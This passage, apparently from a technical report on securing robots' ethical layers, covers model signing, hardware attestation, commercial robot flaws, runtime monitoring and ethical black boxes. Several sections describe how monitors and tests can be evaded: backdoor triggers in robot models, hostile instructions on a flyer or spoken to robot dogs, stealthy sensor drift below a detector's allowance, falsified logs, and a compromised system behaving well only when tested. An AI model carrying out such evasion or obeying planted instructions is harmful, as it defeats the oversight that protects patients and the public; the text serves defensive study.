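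| Simulator | Predicting that people always stop before they reach danger |
| Perception model and its weights | Failing to recognise a person on the floor |
| Language model and constitution | Training the model to disregard one of its rules |
| Settings | Making the output of RoboGuard's language model more random |

The last change made attacks on RoboGuard more successful, even though it seems minor. A full measurement would also cover the software that turns sensor readings into conditions and the software that carries out the ethical layer's decisions.

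Some of the data a robot relies on changes in normal use, so it has no approved hash. RoboGuard's map changes whenever somebody walks into the corridor, and its language model then writes new constraints to match. A manufacturer can list the correct hashes for RoboGuard's language model and general rules, but not for the constraints. A patient's dose also changes, so the robot could require a nurse's signature on each new dose.

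### Signing a model and its rules together

Trained models need signatures more than most software does, because people can't find tampering by reading a model. Google (2025) calls a model an "uninspectable collection of weights" and recommends signing models so that users can check where a model came from and whether anyone has altered it.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format for signing models. The signing program computes a hash for each file that belongs with the model, such as the weights, configuration and datasets, then signs the list of hashes once. The signature goes in a separate file, so developers don't have to repackage the model.

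A robot manufacturer could include the constitution in the same list. If it signed the files separately, an intruder could combine this year's model with last year's constitution, which may not suit that model, and both signatures would still be valid. A single signature over the list would expose the swap.

The format works with several kinds of key, including those from an organisation's own certificate system and those in certificates that developers issue to themselves. A valid signature therefore gives little assurance until someone has specified whose signatures the robot should accept.

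Model signing also doesn't show how a model was made. In a draft proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif notes that signing model files with Sigstore, a widely used signing service, does not cover the origin of the training data. If someone poisons the data before training, the manufacturer will unknowingly sign the damaged model. Later guidance is meant to fill some of this gap. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group CoSAI, calls for tamper-proof records of information about models, and Maruseac and colleagues plan to let developers add details such as the sources of training data. Such records would help investigators trace a poisoned model, but they can't show that the data were harmless.

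A robot that sends its questions to a model in a data centre has no weights to hash. It could ask the data centre for attestation, but it would also need to know that a particular answer came from the attested model. According to Sharif, no production system signs each output in a way that ties it to a model version.

### Attestation on working robots

Some researchers have built parts of this chain into real robots. Gonzales, Liesdyanto and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Zero-Trust for Mission-Critical Robotic Fleets via Hardware Attestation*, fitted a TPM chip to a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot controlled by a Raspberry Pi. Before joining the fleet's network, the robot must answer a challenge that confirms the identity of its chip and checks hashes of its software. The network shuts out any robot without a registered chip. The check delayed start-up by only 314 milliseconds.

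The experiment provides less evidence about altered software, because all four attacks the researchers staged were on the network and none involved a robot with a changed program. The check also happens only once, before the mission.

The TurtleBot3 runs on ROS 2, a widely used set of tools for building robot software from separate programs that exchange messages. By default, these programs do not authenticate one another, and they send commands such as "drive forward" without encryption. An outsider on the same network could send motion commands to a robot that had just passed its attestation. If those commands bypassed the ethical layer, the layer's approved hash would not stop the robot from carrying them out.

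ROS 2 has an optional security system, SROS 2, that authenticates programs with certificates, limits what each may do and encrypts their messages. Gonzales and colleagues think the extra computing makes it too slow for small robots that need tight control loops. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) points out that SROS 2 protects a message once a program has sent it, but can't check that the message matches the physical world. For example, a camera program with a valid certificate can report an empty corridor while somebody is standing in it.

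### Stolen keys, roots of trust and old versions

All of these checks depend on keys staying secret. Anyone who steals the manufacturer's signing key can sign an aggressive scoring program, and secure boot will accept it. Anyone who extracts the attestation key from a robot's TPM can forge evidence that the robot is running approved software, no matter what it is running.

Manufacturers can make a key harder to steal by generating it inside the chip, because, as Birkholz and colleagues note, it then never has to travel through the factory. A key generated elsewhere has to be protected on the way, and encrypting it requires another key, which must also have been delivered safely. If a signing key leaks, D'Onghia and Lioy recommend a secure update that replaces the public key stored in each device. A robot that is switched off or out of contact will keep accepting signatures made with the leaked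 key until the update reaches it.

The start of the chain has no earlier program to check it, so engineers assume that it behaves as expected and call it the root of trust. If a factory installed faulty start-up code in read-only memory, that code could report the approved hash for any bootloader, and every later value in the register would look right. A robot is also harder to protect from people with tools than a server in a locked room, because a care robot spends years among visitors in a family home, and a thief can take a military robot to a laboratory.

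An intruder who doesn't have the signing key may still be able to reinstall an old version of the software, which is called a rollback. Suppose the manufacturer discovers that its mealtime rule fails to alert a nurse when a waking patient has dangerously low blood sugar. It corrects the rule and signs the new file. The old file still has a valid signature, so if an intruder puts it back, secure boot will accept it.

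The usual defence against reinstalling an old signed file is a version number inside the file and a counter in protected hardware that can only go up. Once the robot has accepted version 8, it refuses version 7. A server that performs remote attestation can also remove the old file's hash from its list. Both defences make honest mistakes harder to undo. If version 8 is worse, the manufacturer can't return robots to version 7 and has to sign the old rules again as version 9. If the server removes an old hash too quickly, it will reject robots that haven't had time to update.

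### Old signing keys and cheaper attacks

A manufacturer that guards its private key perfectly can still lose control of its signatures if outsiders can work out the key or forge signatures without it. Robots may stay in service for decades, and an old one may still accept signatures made with a 1024-bit RSA key, whose modulus N has 1,024 binary digits.

A wealthy attacker could now break such keys. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) describes how a team at the company Cognition used its AI coding system to factor RSA-260, a 260-digit test number, in September 2026. The work took about three weeks and roughly $400,000 of computing. The paper estimates that factoring a 1024-bit key, which has about 309 digits, would cost around $30 million. It puts 2048-bit keys about a hundred billion times beyond the reach of ordinary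 computers.

Forging a signature can be easier than finding the private key. Schneier (2026), a security expert, discusses a team that forged 1024-bit RSA signatures without recovering the key, using 1,380 processor-core-years of computing over five months. The attack worked only on signatures without padding, which few real systems use. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November 2026 DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, found ways to forge 1024-bit signatures and factor the keys with less computing. Keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure.

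Hardly anyone would spend millions of dollars to alter one reminder robot. But a manufacturer may use the same signing key for a whole product line, so one successful attack could let an intruder sign software for every robot in that line. Ashby's official modules would be an even better target, since one authority's key could be used to sign the modules for all the robots in a country.

A manufacturer whose robots still trust a 1024-bit key should replace that key soon. The robots will accept a new key only if it is signed with the old one. Once outsiders can forge that signature, they can send the robots a key of their own. If the old public key is in read-only memory, the manufacturer may have to replace the hardware.

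Moving to 2048-bit RSA would protect against the attacks of 2026, but a large enough quantum computer could break that too. According to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, US cybersecurity agencies announced on 2 December that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The agencies, which included the National Security Agency, saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to move faster to quantum-resistant methods. ABC News' *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the companies that support an upgrade. In Geller's *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (2026), experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but that businesses should still adopt new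 algorithms quickly.

For secure boot, D'Onghia and Lioy favour signatures built entirely from hash functions, because cryptographers have studied these functions for a long time. But signatures in one standard version, SLH-DSA, are about 8 to 50 kilobytes long and slow to produce. That would be awkward for a robot that has to sign a quote every few seconds, but it matters less for rules and software, which the manufacturer signs once per release.

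Newer signature methods can fail too. An Anthropic researcher working with the company's Mythos Preview model found an attack that halved the effective key size of HAWK, a quantum-resistant signature scheme that NIST was considering. A robot that may work for twenty years therefore needs a secure way to change its signature method, perhaps more than once.

### The gap between the check and the action

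Even with sound keys and current software, a check only establishes what was true when it took place. The nonce in the hospital exchange proves that the TPM signed the quote after the server sent the number, but not that the measurements are equally recent. If the robot measured its software only when it started on Monday, a quote signed on Friday contains Monday's hashes.

Nikou and colleagues measured how much the age of evidence matters for a fast-moving vehicle. In their experiment, an emergency vehicle asks a roadside computer to give it a green light. The vehicle and the junction were simulated, but the roadside computer was real and had a TPM. A verifier checked the computer's software every two seconds, so the latest evidence could be up to two seconds old when a request arrived. The system then decided within 0.56 seconds in 95% of 50 trials.

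The researchers required the evidence to be no older, by the time of the decision, than the time the vehicle had needed to reach the lights when it made its request. The vehicle therefore had to make the request from at least this far away:

distance = speed × (decision time + age of evidence)

At 110 kilometres an hour, the distance is 17 metres if the evidence is new and 78 metres if it is two seconds old. The verifier's settings also allowed ten seconds between checks, which raises the distance to 323 metres. Of 60 combinations of distance, speed and age of evidence, the system could meet the requirement in 46 with checks every two seconds, but in only 24 with checks every ten. A different age limit would have changed these figures, but the experiment shows that a robot can have valid evidence and still be unable to use it in time.

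The roadside system distinguishes between altered software, evidence that is too old, and decisions that come too late. An operator needs to know which of these occurred because altered software calls for an investigation, while old evidence may only call for more frequent checks. A slow robot on a hospital ward can avoid most of the problem by requesting a fresh check and waiting a second before it acts.

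More frequent checks shorten the gap but do not close it because, as Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge, a device's state can change immediately after it produces its evidence. New rules can arrive through SLEEC@run.time just after the robot has passed a check, so the enforcer should check their signature and version before using them, and the robot should add their hash to the register. An intruder might also change the scoring program in working memory after it has loaded, without altering any file. The file's hash and the register's value would still match the approved ones even though the running program contained the minus sign.

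## Detecting tampering while the robot is operating

Checking a robot's files does not detect changes an intruder makes to a program in working memory, and the intruder may not even need to add code. Abera, Asokan and colleagues (2016) explain in *C-FLAT* that a bug in a running program can let an outsider run pieces of the program's own code in a harmful order, or overwrite a stored value that determines what the program does next.

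A robot whose software is intact can still act on false sensor data, such as a faked satellite signal or a replayed camera recording.

Robots that understand language can also pick up hostile instructions from their surroundings. iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊* describes a demonstration by the security company VicOne at a Taiwanese conference in 2026. A robot dog had learned to make a heart gesture when it saw a picture of a smiling woman and a fighting pose when it saw a boxer. When the researchers laid a conference flyer with bold text about combat over the picture of the woman, the dog raised its fists. In August 2026, Antipov's *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека* reported a demonstration in which speech alone got a robot dog to attack a person.

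An attacker may have trained a harmful behaviour into the robot's model before the manufacturer signed it. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes such a backdoor as a hidden trigger, with the robot behaving normally until the trigger appears and then doing what the attacker chose.

### Flaws in commercial robots

Security researchers have repeatedly found ways to break into commercial robots, particularly those of the Chinese company Unitree, which are cheap enough for researchers to take apart. In September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in Unitree's G1 and H1 humanoids and its four-legged Go2 and B2. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), anyone within Bluetooth range could take complete control of a robot because they all used the same built-in keys. The researchers warned that one infected robot could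 infect others nearby.

Unitree was slow to respond. According to *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), the security group AHA!'s notice about the flaw, the researchers first contacted the company in May 2025, and in July it indicated that a fix might take years. On 29 September, after the flaw had become public, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would soon send them out. AHA! confirmed on 7 October that recent updates had not fixed this flaw.

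Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, found that the G1 also sent data to outside servers every 300 seconds without telling its operator. The data included battery readings, joint measurements and a list of running services. The robot could also send sound and video, but the researchers could not confirm that it did. They still called its security the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot. Their comparison table lists the G1 as having no built-in secrets, although the same paper describes the keys that all the robots share.

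A flaw in the update process matters more for a robot with ethical rules, because an update can replace those rules. NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, warns that outsiders could alter Unitree's firmware updates and the robots would still accept them. Unitree encrypted the updates, but an attacker could obtain the key material. The flaw appeared to affect every model on sale in February 2026, though nobody had publicly described a way to install an altered update without the owner's knowledge.

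In August 2026, Olivier Laflamme published two more ways to take over the G1 EDU, a version of the humanoid. One depended on Unitree's cloud service, which gave a robot's secret key to any logged-in customer without checking who owned the robot. This time the company responded well. Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, reports that Unitree fixed the cloud service within about two months and paid Laflamme a reward.

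The Hacker News could not verify which version of the robot's own software fixed the remaining flaws (*Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026). Version 1.5.5.0, released on 1 September, reportedly blocks the attack, but Laflamme has not tested it (Modern Robotics & A.I., *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers*, 2026). In October, OffSeq listed another critical flaw in the Go2, with no known attacks (*CVE-2026-115995*, 2026).

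Other manufacturers have had similar problems. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes how someone could use a certificate from one Shark robot vacuum to command others, until the company fixed its cloud service in July 2026. Armed forces use Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, a robot dog that anyone on its internal Wi-Fi could steer without logging in. Spain's cybersecurity agency knew of no fix. An open database launched in December 2026 lists 255 flaws specific to robots, and only 127 of them have a confirmed fix.

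A robot may have few known flaws only because nobody has looked for them, so a short list does not show that it is secure. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) compares six four-legged robots and notes that one has no disclosed flaws but also no published independent audit.

Most of these cases are demonstrations by researchers, and none involved a robot with an ethical layer. But Laflamme lists what an intruder could do with a G1, including disabling its collision detection, tampering with its perception and replacing its AI models. Secure boot might catch a replaced model at the next restart, but only if it covered the model files. Detecting the change sooner requires monitoring the robot while it is working.

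### Recording the path a program takes

Abera and colleagues built C-FLAT, which checks what a program does after it has loaded. It divides the program into blocks of instructions and records the order in which they run.

The program of the robot that reminds a patient to take her medicine might have four blocks. Block 1 reads the benefit and harm of the dose, block 2 compares them with the threshold, block 3 accepts her refusal and block 4 reminds her again. The program may take only two paths, 1–2–3 or 1–2–4. A protected part of the processor keeps a running hash of the block numbers, updated in the same way as the TPM's register in measured boot, so each path produces a different final value.

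Before the robot goes into service, a separate computer called the verifier calculates the hash for each permitted path through the program. During operation, the verifier requests the latest hash from the robot, which sends it signed and with a nonce, as in ordinary remote attestation. If an intruder made the program jump straight from block 1 to block 3, the hash would not match that of either permitted path.

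Loops complicate this because repeating a step five times produces a different hash from repeating it six times. C-FLAT therefore measures each loop separately. Its prototype ran on a Raspberry Pi and checked the software of a syringe pump, which had only about 13,000 instructions.

A permitted path can still lead to harm. If an intruder raises the threshold in memory, the program accepts every refusal by the path 1–2–3, which is legitimate for some patients. The verifier can detect the fault only if it has information showing that this patient's figures should have led to block 4. Abera and colleagues exclude attacks that change data without changing the path. The minus sign could be such an attack. If the scoring program multiplies each total by a stored number, changing that number from 1 to −1 leaves the scoring steps the same.

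Recording every step is also too slow for a flying robot. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *ARI*, found that the recorder would have to log more than 3.1 million steps a second in a drone's control software. Applying the existing method unchanged added 522% to the running time, enough to stop the drone from flying. The drone's fastest control loop runs 400 times a second, so each cycle must finish within 2.5 milliseconds. With that overhead, half a millisecond of work would take about 3.1 milliseconds.

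ARI reduces the overhead by dividing the software into sealed compartments. It records the full path only inside the critical compartments, but it records any movement between compartments, so an intruder who takes over the sound-processing code cannot use it to drop the drone's package undetected. When the code that keeps the drone level was marked as critical, the overhead fell to 10.7% and every task met its deadline. ARI also records how long the critical code takes, because a correct command can cause a crash if it comes too late.

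Someone has to decide which compartments are critical. For a robot with ethical rules, these would include the ethical layer and the software that carries out its decisions, and each added compartment takes more time. Like an aircraft's flight recorder, ARI often provides its record to the verifier only after the mission, when it can help an investigation but is too late to prevent harm.

In *ARTO*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) try to shorten this delay. Their system runs a partial check on the robot and leaves the complete check to a remote computer. It also protects selected variables by checking where their values come from, which might catch a raised threshold. In tests on autopilots for robotic vehicles, the extra work stayed within the time available.

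A normal execution path is weak evidence that a neural network made a normal decision, because a typical network carries out nearly the same sequence of multiplications whether it recognises a person or overlooks her. The record also cannot show whether the sensor readings were accurate. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that ARI may help reveal inconsistent readings but cannot confirm an attack on a sensor.

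### Comparing the robot's motion with its commands

A model of a robot's motion provides a check on its sensors. For example, the model can use the commanded wheel speed to predict where the robot should be a moment later. A large gap between the predicted and measured positions means that something is wrong with the motors, the sensors or the model.

Small gaps are normal because wheels slip and sensors are imprecise, so many detectors add up the errors over time. *Stealthy Perception-based Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2023) lists this cumulative-sum method among those widely used in robots such as drones. A simple version is:

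new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + error − allowance)

The detector raises an alarm when the sum passes a limit. Suppose a hospital robot is told to drive at 50 centimetres a second, so it should move 5 centimetres every tenth of a second. Its sensors measure only 4 each time, an error of 1 centimetre. The detector subtracts an allowance of 0.4 centimetres from each error, so the sum grows by 0.6 with each measurement. If the limit is 3 centimetres, the alarm sounds at the sixth measurement, 0.6 seconds after the trouble began. A single bump that caused the same error would add 0.6 once, and the sum would soon fall back to zero.

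In *Exploiting Physical Dynamics to Detect Actuator and Sensor Attacks in Mobile Robots*, Guo, Kim and colleagues (2017) tested a physics-based detector on small wheeled robots. The attacks included signal interference, false sensor readings, physical damage and harmful code set to run at a particular moment. Over 20 experiments, the average rates of false alarms and missed attacks were both below 1%. The average detection delay for each attack was at most 0.4 seconds, in which the hospital robot would travel 20 centimetres.

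A related method uses control invariants, which Choi and colleagues applied to robotic vehicles in 2018. *Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (2025) explains that an invariant is a rule the system must always obey, such as a fixed relation between command and movement. It adds that such rules are hard to keep up to date as a system changes. For example, a care robot that starts carrying heavy trays will accelerate more slowly, and a detector calibrated only for the empty robot may raise a false alarm.

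An intruder who knows the allowance can stay below it. In the hospital example, someone who shifts the reported position by a further 0.4 centimetres at each measurement never raises the sum above zero, yet after a minute the robot is 2.4 metres from its reported position. *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (2022) cites two papers on stealthy attacks against vehicles with control-based protection. A smaller allowance would limit the drift but cause more false alarms.

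An intruder can also replay measurements from a normal day, so that the reported motion matches the prediction whatever the robot is doing. *ViSTR-GP* (2025) counters this for industrial robots by using an overhead camera to track the robot's movements separately. The camera helps only if the intruder does not also control it. The detector also needs to be separate from the controller. *Intrusion Detection and Localization for Networked Embedded Control Systems* (2021) points out that software that takes over a controller can also take over a detector running on it.

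Physics-based detection works best when the robot fails to do what its software commands. The aggressive robot in the shell game followed its software's commands exactly. It walked and pointed normally, but it pointed at the wrong button, so checking its motion against a perfect model would have revealed no error.

### Behaviour hidden in a trained model

A backdoored robot may also move exactly as its software commands and pass every ordinary test. *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (2026) describes robot arms that learned tasks such as sorting screws by colour. The researchers altered five of the training demonstrations, a tenth of the total. The arms still did their normal work successfully in up to 10 of 10 attempts. But when a certain common workshop object was in view, they dropped what they were lifting, also in up to 10 of 10 attempts.

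The trigger may be something a person could not see. In *Silent Sabotage* (2026), the trigger was in the history of a robot controlled by a language model. The harmful behaviour could not begin until the robot had taken 20 steps, so a tester who stopped each trial after 15 would have missed it. The behaviour appeared in every trial except one, where the robot started near the door and finished its task too soon.

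*Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a demonstration in which one spoken word made a robot attack an artificial hand with a toy knife. The harmful behaviour was in a small add-on, and the robot's main model looked normal in security checks.

*TMT* (2026) presents a detector that looks inside the model for signs of a backdoor while the robot works. It needs examples of normal operation but no knowledge of the trigger. One part learns what the model's internal representation of its camera images and instructions normally looks like. Another learns how that representation normally changes from one layer of the network to the next. The detector raises an alarm if either differs too much from normal.

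The researchers trained the detector on three household tasks in simulation and tested it on seven others, with three kinds of backdoor. The delay in the table is the average number of times the model chose its next actions between when the trigger appeared and when the alarm went off.

| What the backdoor does | Attacks detected | Normal runs with a false alarm | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupts the task when a white patch appears | 100% | 0.57% | 0 |
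| Pursues the attacker's goal when a certain object appears | 83.43% | 8.57% | 0.28 |
| Opens the gripper when a certain word and a red dot appear together | 73.6% | 0% | 5.68 |

The redirected robot was hard to detect because each of its actions, such as approaching an object, also occurs in normal work. Another detector, ReDiffuser, caught every attack that disrupted the task but only 15% of those that redirected the robot. Delay in detection matters because, in the gripper attack, a robot holding a knife may drop it before the model has chosen actions five or six times.

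On a real robot arm, TMT detected every attack and raised no false alarms, but the test covered only two tasks with 30 runs each. With zero false alarms in 60 normal runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be up to about 5%.

TMT is also not fully effective until it has seen an attack. The part that tracks changes between layers learns which layer to watch from a confirmed incident on a familiar task. On unfamiliar tasks with the gripper attack, the other part alone caught only 15.2%. A hospital would therefore not have the 73.6% rate in the table until after its first confirmed incident, which could be one that injures somebody.

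The researchers also retrained backdoored models to ignore the trigger, and their success rate when the trigger was present recovered from almost nothing to between 92% and 96%. But this training used matching scenes with and without the trigger, so an owner would first have to find out what the trigger was.

### Test scenarios with known answers

A more direct way to find an inverted rule is to give the ethical layer a problem with an obvious answer. Several times a day, an operator's computer could present the layer with an imaginary scene and check which action it selects, without letting the robot act. In the shell game, the scene might be a person walking towards the wrong button. The helpful program would point at the correct button, while the aggressive program would do nothing.

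Such a test could also catch the raised threshold that C-FLAT might miss. If an imaginary patient refuses insulin she urgently needs, the reminder robot should keep reminding her. A robot that accepts her refusal has the wrong threshold, whatever path its program took. Each test needs an answer that people agree on in advance, so these tests suit emergencies better than dilemmas.

The test has to reach the program that is controlling the robot. If the robot loads a fresh copy of the ethical layer from its files for each test, that copy will give the right answers even if someone has altered the one in memory.

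A compromised robot could still pass a test by detecting it, as Volkswagen's emissions software did. An intruder might keep the original scoring program for inputs that look like tests and use the altered one for everything else. A backdoored model can pass without detecting the test, because it answers normally whenever the trigger is absent.

Operators can make cheating harder by sending new scenes at unpredictable times, in the same form as ordinary sensor data. They can also check real decisions. The robot logs its ethical layer's inputs and choices, and a server with a clean copy of the layer recomputes a random sample of them. The intruder cannot tell which decisions the server will check, but may be able to falsify the log.

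Random testing is unlikely to find a hidden trigger quickly. Suppose the trigger is one word out of 10,000 and each test contains 20 different words picked at random. Each test has a 0.2% chance of including the trigger word, and 1,000 tests have about an 86% chance of including it at least once. But if the trigger also requires a red dot that appears in one test scene out of 1,000, the chance that the word and the dot appear together in any of the 1,000 tests falls to about 0.2%.

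Learned systems also get some answers wrong when nobody has tampered with them, so a single wrong answer from a robot that relies on one is not evidence of tampering. The operator would have to look for an unusual number of failures, or for a failure on a question that the same model had always answered correctly before.

### How many false alarms a fleet produces

A detector that is almost always right can still keep its operators busy. Suppose a company checks 10,000 robots every hour, and each check has a 0.01% chance of raising a false alarm:

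10,000 robots × 24 checks × 0.0001 = 24 false alarms a day

Suppose a company's tampering detector raises 24 false alarms a day. If each takes 15 minutes to investigate, staff spend six hours a day on robots with nothing wrong. Suppose also that an intruder alters one robot a month and the detector always catches it. In a 30-day month, the company gets 720 false alarms and one real one, so staff have good reason to expect that any particular alarm is false.

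Most detectors that researchers have tested on robots are less accurate than this. If each of the 10,000 robots did one task an hour, TMT's rate of 0.57% would produce 1,368 false alarms a day, and its rate of 8.57% would produce more than 20,000. Guo and colleagues' rate of less than 1% is excellent for a laboratory, but a robot that checked itself ten times a second with a 1% rate would raise a false alarm about every ten seconds.

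Checking less often reduces false alarms but gives an intruder more time. With hourly checks, an altered robot may work for almost an hour before anyone notices, but checking every minute would raise false alarms from 24 a day to 1,440. Nikou and colleagues found that the interval between integrity checks mattered about as much as the speed of each decision. Operators can change the interval without new hardware.

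A company could instead require two different detectors to agree before raising an alarm. If each has a 0.01% false-alarm rate and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on the same check only once in 100 million checks, or about once every 14 months for the whole fleet. However, this approach misses more attacks. If each detector independently catches 90% of them, both will catch only 81%. TMT, by contrast, raises an alarm if either of its parts does.

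The harm from a false alarm also depends on how much of the robot it stops. *Resolving Availability and Run-time Integrity Conflicts in Real-Time Embedded Systems* (2025) presents hardware that blocks only the task that broke an integrity rule and lets the others continue. A hospital robot with this hardware might be unable to fetch medicine but still able to move out of a doorway.

In practice, false alarms also don't arrive evenly at one an hour. If the manufacturer sends out a legitimate update that makes every robot brake a little more gently, a motion detector still calibrated for the old braking may raise thousands of alarms on the same morning. If the operator then switches the detector off until the manufacturer has adjusted it, the whole fleet is left unwatched.

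## Failed checks, control of the keys and legal duties

Detecting an altered rule is useful only if the robot then responds sensibly. In Vanderelst and Winfield's 2016 preprint, a robot that fails to authenticate its rules with a server shuts down. In their 2018 version, it loses only its explicit ethics and keeps operating as an ordinary robot. They give no reason for the change.

In *Ethical Regulators and Super-Ethical Systems*, Ashby proposes that a robot would lose only the capability that lacks valid rules. If the robot broke a valid rule or had an invalid module, it would enter fail-safe mode, the evidence would be saved and the authorities would be warned.

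### Stopping a car and stopping a care robot

Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 110 kilometres an hour when a check fails. If the response is to cut power to the computer, the car keeps moving at about 30 metres per second with nothing steering it. Even a controlled stop, slowing by 3 metres per second every second, takes about ten seconds and 156 metres, and the car has to detect obstacles and steer throughout. If an intruder has altered the software for those tasks, the stop depends on compromised programs. A small separate controller with its own sensors would be a safer way to bring the car to the roadside.

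Turning off only the explicit ethics leaves the car with its ordinary collision avoidance, which may be enough to reach a safe place. That doesn't justify letting the car finish its journey, because whoever changed the rules may also have changed something else. Ashby's response would in effect disable the whole car if the missing module contains the traffic rules, and he doesn't explain how to stop a car that is already moving.

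A care robot is easier to stop, but its patients may depend on it. If it is lifting a patient, it should lower her onto the bed before refusing further lifts. Shutting it down completely would also end its reminders and emergency calls. Ashby's approach suits this robot better, because the robot could lose access to the medicine cabinet and still call for help.

Turning off the ethical layer would work well in the shell game, because the assistant had no goal of its own and stayed where it was until that layer gave it something to do. With the layer off, the woman would choose a button at random and win about half the time, whereas the aggressive robot made her lose every time. A robot that runs on a language model has no harmless program to fall back on. If the operator removes its constitution, the same model keeps planning its actions without the rules.

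| Response | Moving car | Care robot | What an attacker gains by triggering it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disable the robot | Safe only after a controlled stop | The patient loses reminders and emergency calls | The power to halt robots, perhaps a whole fleet |
| Disable the explicit ethics | Can drive to the roadside with ordinary collision avoidance | The robot may accept every refusal or none | A robot without ethical rules |
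| Disable the affected capability | Same as disabling the car, if it lacks traffic rules | Cannot fetch medicine but can call for help | The power to withhold a chosen service |

The last column matters because an attacker can make a check fail without being able to forge anything. Jamming the wireless network or corrupting one character in a settings file may be enough. Designers should therefore choose a response they would be willing to let a stranger trigger at the worst possible moment, and the 2018 response is a poor choice by that standard.

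It helps to treat a missing answer from the server differently from a wrong hash, because networks often fail, while a wrong hash means that a file has changed. A robot that cannot reach the server could keep working for an hour on its last valid result, though an intruder who altered its program and then cut the network would also get that hour. The operator could reduce the risk by allowing only tasks such as emergency calls during that time. False alarms are another reason for restraint. Under the 2016 response, the 24 false alarms a day in the fleet of 10,000 robots would leave up to 24 people a day without a working robot.

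Ashby also suggests building the highest-level laws into hardware. A robot with invalid rules could then fall back on those laws instead of having no rules at all. Software updates could not correct the hardware laws, so they would have to be few and simple.

A robot that fails an integrity check needs a second way to alert a maintenance engineer, because an attacker who has cut its main connection has also cut off any warning sent over it. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Accident Investigation*, imagine a similar problem. An elderly woman called Rose falls while reaching for a high cupboard. Her robot should detect the fall and raise the alarm, but it has lost its connection to the hub that links it to the sensors in her home. It has been asking aloud for help with the connection, but Rose probably did not understand the problem. The imaginary investigators recommend adding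 a second communication channel over the mobile phone network and having the robot alert a maintenance engineer instead of Rose.

### The ethical black box

Preserving evidence requires a record made before anyone knew something was wrong. In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), Winfield and Jirotka proposed that robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. They call it an ethical black box because they think it would be unethical not to have one. According to Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022), their project built and tested versions for two small robots, the e-puck and the MIRO.

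*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) contains the draft standard. The box receives data from the robot but sends nothing back, so it cannot affect what the robot does. Each record has the date and time and may include motor commands, actual joint positions, sensor readings, camera images, the user's commands and the robot's decision with its reason. The suggested default is to record movements and short-range sensor readings every two seconds and a camera image every ten.

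These settings would leave an investigator of the shell-game robot short of evidence. Its ethical layer made a decision about once a second, so a record every two seconds would miss about half the decisions. The decision field is also optional, and even a complete list of decisions would show only that the robot pointed at the wrong button. It might have done so because somebody told it the wrong answer, it predicted the woman's path badly, or the minus sign caused the error. To tell these apart, an investigator would need the predicted positions, the separate scores and the totals. Charisi and colleagues propose recording this kind of detail about the ethical governor's internal states in the moments before an accident.

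The investigator would also need to know which program was running. The draft has a field for the robot's version number, also optional, but no field for a hash of its software or rules. A manufacturer could put the hash in one of the fields the draft leaves free.

When the box is full, it overwrites its oldest records. An aircraft recorder typically keeps 17 to 25 hours of data, and a car's may keep as little as 30 seconds. A robot with room for 100,000 records, written every two seconds, would keep about 55 hours. If an intruder changed the robot's rules on Monday and the robot hurt somebody on Friday, the record of the change would be gone. The box should therefore stop overwriting, or copy its contents elsewhere, when a check fails.

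Each record in the draft ends with a checksum, a short number computed from its contents by a non-cryptographic hash function. The checksum reveals accidental damage, but anyone who edits a record on purpose can compute a new one to match. A stronger method chains the records with a running hash, as measured boot does with the programs it starts. If somebody deletes the record of the robot pointing at the wrong button, every later chain value changes. An intruder with full control of the robot could recompute them all, so the robot should sign the latest value and send it to an outside server every minute or so, because the intruder cannot change values already sent. When the box overwrites old records, it has to keep the chain value from just before the oldest surviving record, or nobody can check the records that remain.

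This protection is useful only if the records were accurate when written. An intruder who controls the software that writes them can insert false accounts of the robot's decisions, and the chain will preserve those too. Ashby recommends several independent witnesses as an alternative to a secure audit trail, but having both is sensible. For example, a hospital might compare the robot's log with the medicine cabinet's record of when it opened.

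Rose's case shows how investigators combine such evidence. The black box contained no record of her fall, but it showed that the connection had been intermittent over the previous 24 hours and that the robot's sensors were producing errors. A cleaner explained that she regularly wiped the robot with disinfectant, which had almost certainly damaged the sensors. The investigators then used why-because analysis, which counts one event as a cause of another only if the second would not have happened without the first. They concluded that the robot had not caused the fall but had failed to raise the alarm. Rose had forgotten to wear her emergency bracelet, but it would not have helped because its signal went through the same faulty connection.

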